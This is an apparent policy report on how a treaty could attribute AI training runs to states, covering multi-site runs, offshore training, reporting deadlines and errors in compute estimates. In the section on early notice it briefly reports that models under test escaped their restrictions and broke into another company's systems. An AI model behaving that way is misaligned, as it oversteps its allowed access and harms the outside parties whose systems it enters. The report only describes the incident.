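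Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a feasible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. Such a network could fit within the United States, but in Europe or Southeast Asia it would probably cross several borders.

Training runs over the ordinary internet have already crossed borders, but they are much smaller. In 2024 Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes up to 14 groups of machines working at once on three continents, with computing power provided by 30 independent organisations.

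*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, that anyone could help train without approval. If it was trained on as many tokens as INTELLECT-1, it used about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about seven times as much as INTELLECT-1 but less than 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP. Researchers studying decentralised training have found that deliberately dispersed runs would be hard to detect.

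### Adding up sites within one country

If a run *r* uses several sites, and *C_i(r)* is the computation at site *i*, its size is simply

$$C(r) = \sum_i C_i(r)$$

If a developer splits a training run across three sites, doing 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the first, 4 × 10^25 at the second and 3 × 10^25 at the third, the run totals 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a treaty that measured each site separately, it would count as three smaller runs.

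The treaty also has to define which sites belong together, as does an American export rule of November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

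That definition leaves operators unsure whether two sites with an ordinary network connection count as linked. A treaty about training can use a simpler test. Two sites belong to the same run if each helps update the same model's parameters or generates attempts used to train it, however the sites are connected.

### Six attribution rules applied to one run

Suppose a developer based in state A carries out a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with 60 per cent of the computation in state B and 40 per cent in state C. A company from state D owns the chips, and only the developer keeps the finished model. The table shows how much computation each rule would attribute to each state, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

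| Attribution rule | A | B | C | D | States above 2 × 10^26 | States above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | None | B and C |
| Developer's headquarters | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | A |
| Owner of the chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | D | D |
| Control of the finished model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | A |
| Equal division among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | None | None |
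| Full count for every state involved | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | All four | All four |

**Location** identifies the states that can physically control the run, since B and C can send inspectors, cut the electricity or seize the chips. But they may have contributed little besides land and electricity. Each site holds a copy of the model during training, but the developer can delete it afterwards, and B and C may have no right to use it. Under the higher threshold, a location rule would not reclassify any state because of the run. Under the lower one, it would give B and C the duties of advanced AI states and leave A with none.

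The result of a location rule also depends on how the developer divides its work. If it moved a tenth of the run from C to B, both states would cross a threshold even though neither's AI ability had changed. B would have 2.1 × 10^26, above the higher threshold, and C would have 0.9 × 10^26, below the lower one.

**The developer's headquarters** is usually a better guide to the location of the people who planned the run and could plan another, so it suits an indicator of a state's ability. But it can exaggerate A's independence, because A's developer could not repeat the run if it had no chips at home and B and C refused to host its runs.

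The treaty would have to define "headquarters." Gemini 1.0 Ultra would belong to Britain if the treaty used the headquarters of its developer, Google DeepMind, but to the United States if it used those of the ultimate parent. Place of registration would be a worse test than either. Alibaba's parent company is run from Hangzhou but registered in the Cayman Islands, so this test would assign its runs to a territory that is not an AI power.

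Epoch assigns countries by organisation, so the earlier ranking of states by largest run already uses a version of the headquarters rule. Public information is too incomplete to produce a similar ranking based on where the runs took place. *Gemini*, for example, mentions "multiple datacenters" without naming their countries.

**Ownership of the chips** shows who paid for the hardware and can refuse to rent it out. In the example, though, the company from D may know little about its customer's model. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, an ownership rule would classify states largely by the nationality of cloud companies. A developer could also change the result by renting the same amount of computing from a company of a different nationality.

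**Control of the finished model** comes closest to identifying who benefits from the run, but it is the hardest to verify. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on one hard drive. If A's developer secretly gave B's government a copy, inspectors could easily miss it. The rule also can't single out one state when a developer publishes its model, since every state can then have it. Drafters could avoid the publication problem by considering only who controlled the model when training ended.

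*Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the American export framework of January 2025 controlled the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some models produced abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that category from the regulations.

**Equal division** suits statistics better than treaty duties. Poleg divides a model's training compute equally among the countries of the organisations that developed it, so that the world total counts each model once. In a treaty, this would let states lower their scores by adding partners. Dividing a run of 3 × 10^26 among three states gives each 10^26, and adding a fourth would put them all below the threshold. Poleg's method would not divide the run in the example, because only one organisation, from A, developed the model.

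**Full counting** removes that incentive, because dividing the work doesn't lower any state's score. But a single run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would add a combined 12 × 10^26 FLOP to the four states' records. C might refuse to host even a small part of a foreign run if doing so brought the duties of the top tier. A minimum share, such as a tenth of the computation, would spare minor hosts those duties, but it would also give developers a reason to keep each host's share just below the minimum.

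A treaty could use the headquarters of the ultimate parent to set tiers and still require host states to report large runs in their territory. In the example, B and C would report 1.8 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26, and A's developer would report 3 × 10^26. If B's and C's figures didn't add up to the developer's, inspectors would know that at least one report was wrong. This would be a stronger check than asking the developer for two estimates, because the figures would come from different governments, although B and C might just pass on what the developer told them.

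The treaty would also need a fallback rule for developers based in non-member states. If A never joined, a headquarters rule would attribute the run to a state with no treaty duties. If B and C had to monitor the part of the run on their own territory, the chips would at least stay open to inspection.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies have trained some of their best models outside China. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted by The Irish Times. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. One exception was DeepSeek, which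 trained in China and had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans.

The companies typically leased data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese firms. If a Chinese developer did a run in Malaysia on a Singaporean firm's chips, a location rule would assign the run to Malaysia, an ownership rule to Singapore, and the headquarters and control rules to China.

A rule that assigns runs by location could misclassify Malaysia. If a foreign company used the whole Nusajaya data centre, with its 280,000 H100-equivalents, for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete a run of about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the rule, Malaysia would then have the second-largest known run in the world, although no Malaysian developer appeared on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

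The same rule would make China look weaker than it is. If Chinese companies did all their largest recent runs abroad, China's score would depend on domestic runs such as Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which Epoch estimates at just above 10^25 FLOP. China could then drop below that line while Alibaba and ByteDance kept training much larger models abroad.

Asia Times reports that Chinese companies can train these models abroad and then deploy them in China. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the data-centre company GDS Holdings, told the outlet that American controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of AI data or trained models. Under the headquarters rule, the run therefore counts toward the country that ends up using the model, at least in this case.

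Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so a developer that adapts a model to a Chinese client's data must do that training in China. If the earlier training took place abroad, a location rule would split the model's training between two states, with nearly all the FLOP counted abroad.

American officials have gradually moved from controlling where chips go to controlling who uses them. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dates the first step to November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country, even if the company itself is elsewhere, as with a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia.

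BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A non-Chinese data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer use them remotely, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of such past arrangements.

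That rule extended the headquarters test to rented computing. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around chip controls. Data centres already providing significant computing to customers covered by the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's threshold is low for this purpose, since 760 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

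A treaty body could use the records that companies keep to comply with American rules on AI chip sales. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the requirement that data centres and chip exporters investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries. This is most of the information needed to apply a headquarters rule. But the American government would be an awkward source for a treaty with China, and its rules don't reach data centres that use only Chinese-made chips.

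The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying users with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules because of who uses them. This matters in practice because American and Chinese companies are both investing billions of dollars in data centres there, as Satariano and Wu (2026) describe in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, a New York Times article in Portuguese translation.

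Companies could respond to a headquarters rule by moving their headquarters. Singapore is already sensitive about being used this way. After the November rule, a government spokesperson said the country did not condone companies "using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). A rule based on the ultimate parent's headquarters would cover a subsidiary abroad, but not a company that moves its top management too. A treaty could keep attributing a developer's runs to its former home state for a few years after a move, or attribute them based on where most of its researchers work.

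The Southeast Asian arrangement may be shrinking. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, predicted that the new rule would hurt Chinese companies that train in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Nvidia had told local partners about a temporary halt to shipments. If Chinese developers bring their largest runs home, most of those runs will count as China's whether they are assigned by location or by the developer's headquarters. A treaty that relied on location would then record a sudden rise in China's AI ability, although the developers had only changed data centres.

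### American companies abroad

American developers are also planning large sites in other countries. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate it. If OpenAI carried out a run of 10^27 FLOP there, a location rule would increase the size of the Emirates' largest run more than 200-fold, from 4.3 × 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, even though the university behind K2-Horizon would be no better at training models.

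Still, hosting such a site would give the Emirates some power. A government with a gigawatt of AI chips on its territory could demand a share of the computing, or take over the site in a crisis. A headquarters rule would not account for this, but the treaty could do so by separately measuring the computing capacity in each state. That measure would also cover chips that only serve users.

European sites can involve even more countries. In July 2025, OpenAI announced plans for Stargate Norway, a data center in Norway to be owned by a joint venture between the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker. A large OpenAI training run there would belong to Norway if runs are assigned by location, and to the United States if they are assigned by the developer's headquarters. A rule based on who owns the site would have to divide the run between Britain and Norway or assign it to the country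 of the partner with more control, which is difficult if each owns half.

Regulators can track location and ownership together. Under the January 2025 export framework, BIS generally counted chips against the allocation of the country that hosted them, unless the company had its own allocation. Certain approved companies also had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and its listed partner countries, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. BIS never enforced the framework, so companies did not have to show whether they could report this information accurately. Even so, the framework was designed to add up a company's chips worldwide and then determine where they were, as a treaty body would have to do for a run across several countries.

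### Joint projects and volunteer networks

A headquarters rule works less well when several states develop a model together. OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, brings together about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres to train open models on public supercomputers. No single member is the developer, and its coordinating office may be in a country that does little of the work.

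Suppose ten states jointly carried out a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Equal division would attribute 3 × 10^24 to each, and none would cross a threshold of 10^25. Full counting would attribute the whole run to each state and put all ten above the threshold, including any that contributed only a small team of staff. A treaty could instead treat the project as a single unit with its own duties, and require the members to name one state or joint body to answer for it. Proposals for an international AI laboratory would need the same provision. Otherwise, the host country might be credited with the largest run in the world even if it had provided only the building.

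The participants would still need a limit on what they could do with the finished model. If each state received a copy and could train it further at home, that training should count for the state that did it. Once a state's own developers had added a substantial amount of training, the treaty could also count the shared run toward that state, because it would have shown that it could build on the model independently.

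Volunteer networks are the hardest case. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes how 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days while contributors came and went. The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and split the model among the machines, so an ordinary participant held only part of it. A location rule would require knowing where all 330 machines were, and an ownership rule would require knowing their owners' nationalities. Full counting would be absurd, since one person with a gaming computer could add the entire run to their country's record.

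The headquarters rule at least identifies the organisation that runs the network, in this case Pluralis Research. It would not work if an informal online group with no office or legal existence had organised the training. A treaty could then attribute the run to any state that contributed more than a minimum share, but a widely dispersed network might have no such state.

This gap doesn't matter at the current size of these runs. Epoch AI estimates that decentralised training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year, but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. They could still reach a fixed threshold sooner. If Covenant-72B took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP and twentyfold annual growth continued, a volunteer network would pass 10^26 FLOP in early 2028.

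## How long after a run would other states learn of it?

States relying on public information would have learned of the GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra training runs roughly four to nine months after the runs crossed a threshold, when OpenAI released the models. They still would not have learned how large the runs were, because OpenAI has not published the size of either. A treaty could shorten the delay by requiring developers to report runs before training starts, but governments would then be acting on plans, which developers often change.

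### Two runs from start to release

A large run begins when a developer sets aside the chips, sometimes months before training. The run usually crosses the threshold during pretraining. Once RL has made the model useful, the developer's staff start working with it. Customers get it later, and outsiders estimate its compute last of all. If the developer trains at a steady pace, a run that takes time *T* and ends at *C* FLOP crosses a threshold of *θ* FLOP after

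$$t = T \times \frac{\theta}{C}$$

Alan Thompson of the commentary site LifeArchitect estimates in *GPT 4* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 from May to August 2022. If the run took 90 days and reached 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, it crossed 10^25 FLOP after about 43 days, near the end of June. OpenAI says it then spent eight months on safety research and testing before releasing the model in March 2023.

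Thompson's *GPT-6* places GPT-6 Astra's pretraining between January and July 2026. Under the central assumptions used earlier for Astra, OpenAI would have performed about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP a day and crossed 10^26 FLOP after 13 days. It would have crossed in mid-January if it started at the beginning of the year, or in mid-May if it did all the pretraining in the 90 days to the end of July.

| Step | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra |
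|---|---|---|
| Training starts | May 2022 (estimate) | January to May 2026 (estimate) |
| Run crosses the threshold | End of June 2022, for 10^25 FLOP | Mid-January to mid-May 2026, for 10^26 FLOP |
| Pretraining ends | August 2022 (estimate) | July 2026 (estimate) |
| OpenAI has a working model | August 2022 | By 1 August 2026 |
| First customers get the model | 14 March 2023 | 3 September 2026 |
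| Time from crossing to release | About 8½ months | About 3½ to 7½ months |
| OpenAI publishes the FLOP | Never | Not by December 2026 |

Most of the lag for GPT-4 came after training ended, whereas Astra's was probably mostly the training itself. OpenAI now releases models much sooner after it finishes training them. According to Thompson, OpenAI finished training GPT-5.5 in March 2026 and released it on 23 April. If developers had been required to report a run when training ended, other states would have learned of GPT-4 about seven months earlier, but of Astra only a month or two earlier.

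Longer runs would lengthen the part of the lag that falls within training. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A nine-month run that ended at 10^27 FLOP would cross 10^26 after 27 days and still have eight months to go.

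Other states could have heard hints of Astra before its release. On 12 March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an infrastructure conference that the company was training "the best model in the world hopefully by a lot" at its site in Abilene, Texas. Thompson thinks Altman probably meant GPT-6, but OpenAI finished GPT-5.5 that month, so a foreign government couldn't have been sure which model he meant.

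The evidence was much clearer by August. On August 1, OpenAI credited "an internal version of Astra" with the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Six days later, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Neither announcement gave the size of the run. Even at the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave only the number of chips and declined to discuss the model's internal details in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

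Independent estimates of training compute usually have to wait until a model is released. To find models that might exceed 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched public test results for any that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above that threshold. Those results only include models that were available for testing. Estimates may remain uncertain even after release. Epoch AI could compare GPT-5's training compute with GPT-4.5's but could not give a firm total.

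### Models that stay inside the company

If a developer never releases a model, other states may never learn the size of the run. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the internal model that had produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow a month earlier. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking compute" on average. That figure covers only the use of the finished model, and OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it took to train.

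It had done much the same in August, when it put the cost of the tokens behind its ten earlier results at roughly $2,000. An independent panel of mathematicians has since asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and compute cost behind each result, and to stop testing hard problems on private models. The panel worries about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". A company could publish everything the panel wants about each result without revealing the size of a training run.

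OpenAI may since have released the mathematics model under another name. It launched a new Astra in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but outsiders can't assume it is the same model. The autumn case wasn't unusual. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran another internal model on ten research problems in February.

A foreign government could conclude from the manuscripts that an American company had a model that was better at mathematics than any on sale. It could not tell whether the improvement came from a larger run, better training methods or more computation per problem. Only a larger run would raise the American score under this indicator.

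A model can also strengthen a state before anyone outside the developer has access to it. A TIME report from 26 August, which Thompson quotes, describes Astra running experiments inside OpenAI's code base and doing work that had previously taken a human researcher a week. Customers got access eight days after the report. If a treaty dated training runs from the model's release, a state could use a model for months to build the next one before the first counted towards its tier.

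### How a late figure distorts the measurement

If the largest run in the world grows by a factor *g* each year, a figure that is *m* months old understates the frontier by a factor of

$$g^{m/12}$$

The table shows the result for the fivefold growth that Epoch estimates, for fourfold growth, and for the slower pace between Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Age of the figure | Fivefold growth | Fourfold growth | 1.6-fold growth |
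|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 months | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

At fivefold annual growth, a treaty body that set its threshold at a tenth of a nine-month-old record would be setting it at about a thirty-third of the current record. Drafters who wanted the top tier to cover states up to 17 months behind the leader would end up covering states up to 26 months behind, because the nine-month delay adds to the 17.

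A treaty body could correct for this by raising the threshold in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest something similar for the EU, where a regulator that reviewed its threshold every six months would allow for training compute to double between reviews. The correction is reasonable for the frontier as a whole, where several companies take turns setting the record.

The formula would be a bad way to estimate one state's largest run, because that figure stays the same until a developer beats it and then jumps. When Grok-3 came out, the previous day's record was too low by a factor of nine, but the formula would have predicted almost no error.

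The formula can be just as wrong by overestimating a state's largest run. China's largest known run dates from August 2024. Extending it to December 2026 at fivefold annual growth would multiply it by almost 40, to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is more than the published estimate for Astra. If no Chinese developer has done a larger run, the old figure is still correct. A treaty body should therefore not change a state's own figure until it has evidence of a new run.

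With a fixed threshold, a delay matters only while a state is classified as below it. The American record passed 10^26 FLOP no later than February 2025, so a late report of a larger American run since then could not have changed the country's tier. If other states were late to learn of the first Chinese run above 10^26 FLOP, China would keep its lighter duties until they did.

### When should a developer have to report?

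Erben and colleagues list six stages at which a developer learns more about a coming run. The table applies their typical timings to a hypothetical run that takes 180 days, ends at 10^27 FLOP and leads to a release 60 days later. It also includes the release and the point at which the run crosses 10^26 FLOP, which is day 18 at a steady pace.

| When the duty to report arises | Timing relative to the crossing | What the developer knows by then |
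|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3½ to 12½ months before | Maximum compute available, approximate model size |
| Design of the model | 1½ to 3½ months before | Amount of training data, preliminary plan |
| Small-scale experiments | 1 to 2 months before | Tested design, better compute estimate |
| Commitment of chips | 3 to 4½ weeks before | Final settings and chips assigned |
| Start of training | 18 days before | How fast the chips actually run |
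| Crossing | Same day | FLOP so far |
| End of training | 5 months after | Final FLOP |
| Release | 7 months after | Final FLOP |

Erben and colleagues recommend giving notice when the developer commits chips to a run. By then the developer has a good estimate of the run's computation but has not yet used most of it. They think notice at the end of training would be perfectly accurate but too late to prevent anything. It would still be useful for a tier test, since a state can take on heavier duties after a run, but at fivefold growth the figure would already be out of date by a factor of two.

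The EU's rule could trigger notification at several of these stages. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations or of knowing that it will. The Act doesn't define when a provider "knows", and Erben and colleagues want the Commission to explain what counts as reasonable certainty. A cautious company might report when it commits the chips, but a reluctant one might wait until its count reaches the threshold.

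At the rate assumed for Astra, a developer would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 31 hours and 10^26 in 13 days. A company that first "knew" on the day training started could therefore pass both thresholds before its notice was due two weeks later. To give warning before a threshold is passed, a treaty would need to set its deadline before training starts rather than after a discovery.

The Act may not cover models that stay inside a company. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company with a purely internal model could argue that it had nothing to report. This limit is sensible for a market regulator, but a treaty that copied it would not cover the model behind the October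 manuscripts.

American rules have moved towards later disclosure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "ongoing or planned" training, so the government could have learned of a run before it began. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California could learn of a powerful unreleased model from these summaries, but the law doesn't require developers to report a FLOP total for each run.

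Some kinds of training have no clear point at which a developer should give notice. If a developer keeps updating one model indefinitely, Erben and colleagues propose that it report when it commits to a plan that is expected to exceed the threshold within a set period. If one company builds on another's model, notice would be due once the combined total seems reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. The second company would need to know the first one's total, which companies often keep secret.

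### The cost of early notice

Early notices will often turn out to be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restrictions and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August, it said its largest planned RL run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

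The figure in a notice of that RL run filed in early July would have looked too high a month later and roughly right again by September. The dates of the pause are also easy to confuse. Thompson dates the two-week pause to 14–28 August, but OpenAI was already describing it in the past tense on 18 August, and the run it restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra.

Developers also abandon runs, or shrink them to get a product out sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If a treaty body reclassified states based on planned runs, it would sometimes do so for runs that never happened. Waiting until it was certain would mean acting only at the end of training.

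A state could exploit this too. Erben and colleagues warn that when a threshold depends on the largest known run, leading companies may time or shape their disclosures to influence it. If the line were one tenth of the largest declared run, a developer that announced a run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the line to 10^27 FLOP and put every other state below it. A relative line should therefore count only computation that has already taken place.

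Secrecy is a harder problem than error. A notice during infrastructure planning might reveal a model's rough size and design, details that Brockman would not discuss even after OpenAI had finished its model. The date alone would be valuable to a competitor because, according to TIME, companies measure their technical leads in weeks. If the project were military, a rival could use advance notice to decide which data centre to spy on or sabotage, and when.

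Drafters could reduce these drawbacks by splitting the notice in two. When a developer committed the chips, it would report only a range of FLOP and a rough completion date, which the treaty body would keep confidential. When the run crossed the threshold, the developer would confirm it, and only this second report would start a review of the state's tier. If the run were abandoned before then, the first notice would lapse. Governments would get somewhat less warning than a notice a year ahead would give them, but most of that extra warning would concern runs that nobody had finished designing.

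### From the developer to the treaty body

Under every existing rule, the developer reports to a regulator that governs it. A treaty adds two steps, because the government must pass the information on and the treaty body must tell the other members. If the developer took two weeks to report, its government a month to check the report and the treaty body another month to circulate it, the lag would be about two and a half months. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, it would by then be about 1.4 times the reported size.

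Fixed reporting dates could easily add months of delay. If governments filed once a year, a run that crossed the threshold just after the deadline would go unreported for 12 months, and the average wait would be six months. That would undo most of the benefit of developers giving prompt notice. A treaty should require a separate report for each crossing and use annual filings only to check that no report is missing.

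The release of Astra shows how much earlier a home government can learn of a model than other governments. Altman demonstrated the model to policymakers and regulators in Washington in the last week of July, according to a report in The Information that Thompson quotes. In August a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials also reviewed the model before its launch.

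*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this review was voluntary. The European Commission's power to evaluate a model begins only once it is on the market, so the American government had at least a month's head start. It saw the model's abilities, but there is no public sign that OpenAI gave it a FLOP total. If a treaty had required Washington to report the size of the run in July, officials might have had to ask OpenAI for it.

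A government can report only what its own law entitles it to know. Since President Trump revoked the executive order, American officials have depended on cooperation from developers or on state laws such as California's. A treaty would have to require each member to pass a reporting law and penalise companies that ignored it. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its global revenue, whichever is higher, but a treaty body could not fine a foreign company.

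Governments would also have a reason to stay silent, because crossing the threshold brings heavier duties. Drafters could weaken that incentive by dating a state's new duties from the crossing. A government that reported six months late would then owe six months of missed inspections or declarations. This would work best for duties that a state can make up afterwards, since inspectors can't observe a run that has already finished.

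When a government doesn't report a run, other members need a way to raise the matter. Erben and colleagues note that the European Commission could classify a model on its own initiative if the provider failed to notify it. A treaty body might similarly ask a government about a suspected run, set a deadline for an answer, and provisionally treat the run as having crossed the threshold if the government didn't reply in time. The body would need reasonable grounds for asking, such as a host country's report of a large foreign run. Without that requirement, it could make any government account for every busy data centre.

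This procedure would be least effective against a state that secretly trained a model at home on its own chips. The government would be the developer, so no company would have to file a report and no host country would see the run. Other states might learn of it only from a defector, a spy or the model's effects.

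## Is one large run a sound basis for classifying a whole state?

A run above the threshold is strong evidence that a state has an advanced AI developer. The absence of such a run is only weak evidence that it has none, because a state can do a lot of training in runs just below the threshold. Chinese models also come close to the best American ones, although China's largest known run is far smaller. A state's largest run is therefore a reasonable ground for reviewing its tier, but a treaty also needs other grounds.

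### What a maximum leaves out

Suppose State A's only AI developer carries out one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then stops training. In the same year, developers in State B carry out twelve runs of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, or 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP in all. State B has used almost five times as much training compute, but only State A has had a run above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

State B has plenty of hardware. To do that much training in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, it would need about 77,000 H100s running continuously. If one fast network connected them, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 38 days. State B may stay below the threshold only because its developers prefer smaller runs, or because several companies split the chips between them.

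State B may also end the year with the better model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If State A finished its run in January and State B finished its last one in December, the 8 × 10^25 FLOP in State B's run would be worth about 2.2 × 10^26 at January's efficiency, slightly more than State A's run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites slower progress, equivalent to a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, State B's last run would be worth about 1.9 × 10^26, still nearly as much as State A's.

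Larger data centres will make it easier to do a lot of training in medium-sized runs. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month. At that capacity, it could do State B's whole year of training in about six days.

Some dangerous models take very little training, so the size of a state's largest run does not show whether the state has them. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

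### Errors push the largest run upwards

When outsiders estimate several runs, the one that comes out largest is often one that they overestimated. The effect is easy to calculate if the errors follow a log-normal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be double the true figure as half of it. Let *C* be the true size of a run and *Ĉ* the estimate, with a factor of two as one standard deviation:

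$$\log_2 \hat{C} = \log_2 C + Z, \qquad Z \sim N(0,1)$$

About two thirds of estimates then fall between half and twice the true size. This is slightly better than Epoch AI achieves from test scores. The chance that a run appears to exceed a threshold *θ* is

$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(\log_2 \frac{\theta}{C}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For a true run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP and a threshold of 10^26, *p* is about 30 per cent. If a state has *n* such runs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears to cross is

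$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With five runs, this comes to 84 per cent. A state that has never crossed the threshold would probably appear to have crossed it.

By the same calculation, State A's run of 2 × 10^26 would appear to be above the threshold 84 per cent of the time. Each of State B's twelve runs has only a 37 per cent chance of appearing to cross it, but the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. A treaty body that relied on outside estimates would therefore be more likely to promote State B, which never crossed the threshold, than State A, which did. That might not be a bad outcome, given how much training State B does, but its government could fairly object that the finding was false.

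In practice the errors would be partly correlated, because an outsider who overestimates utilisation for one of a company's runs will probably do the same for the others. If half the error variance is common to all five runs of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance of at least one false crossing falls from 84 to about 64 per cent.

A treaty body could allow a margin for error by acting only on estimates well above the threshold. The table shows how often each state would then appear to cross, assuming the errors are independent.

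| Estimate required (FLOP) | State A, one run of 2 × 10^26 | State B, twelve runs of 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 2.0 × 10^26 | 50% | 69% |
| 3.1 × 10^26 | 26% | 26% |

The highest of these figures would limit false alarms to 5 per cent for a single run of exactly 10^26 FLOP. Even with that margin, the treaty body couldn't tell the two states apart and would usually miss State A.

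Requiring two crossings would be even worse. State A could never qualify because it has only one run, while State B would appear to cross at least twice 97 per cent of the time.

Better data would help much more than a wider margin. The European Commission asks for developers' figures to be accurate to within 30 per cent. If they were, a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP could appear no larger than 9.1 × 10^25. An outside estimate is enough to justify asking a government for records, but not to change the state's tier.

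### Does a larger run mean better AI?

Even if measured perfectly, the size of a training run is useful for classifying states only if larger runs generally produce more capable models. Epoch AI combines models' results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes each model's training compute alongside its score where an estimate is available.

| Model | State | Version released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
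|---|---|---|---|---|
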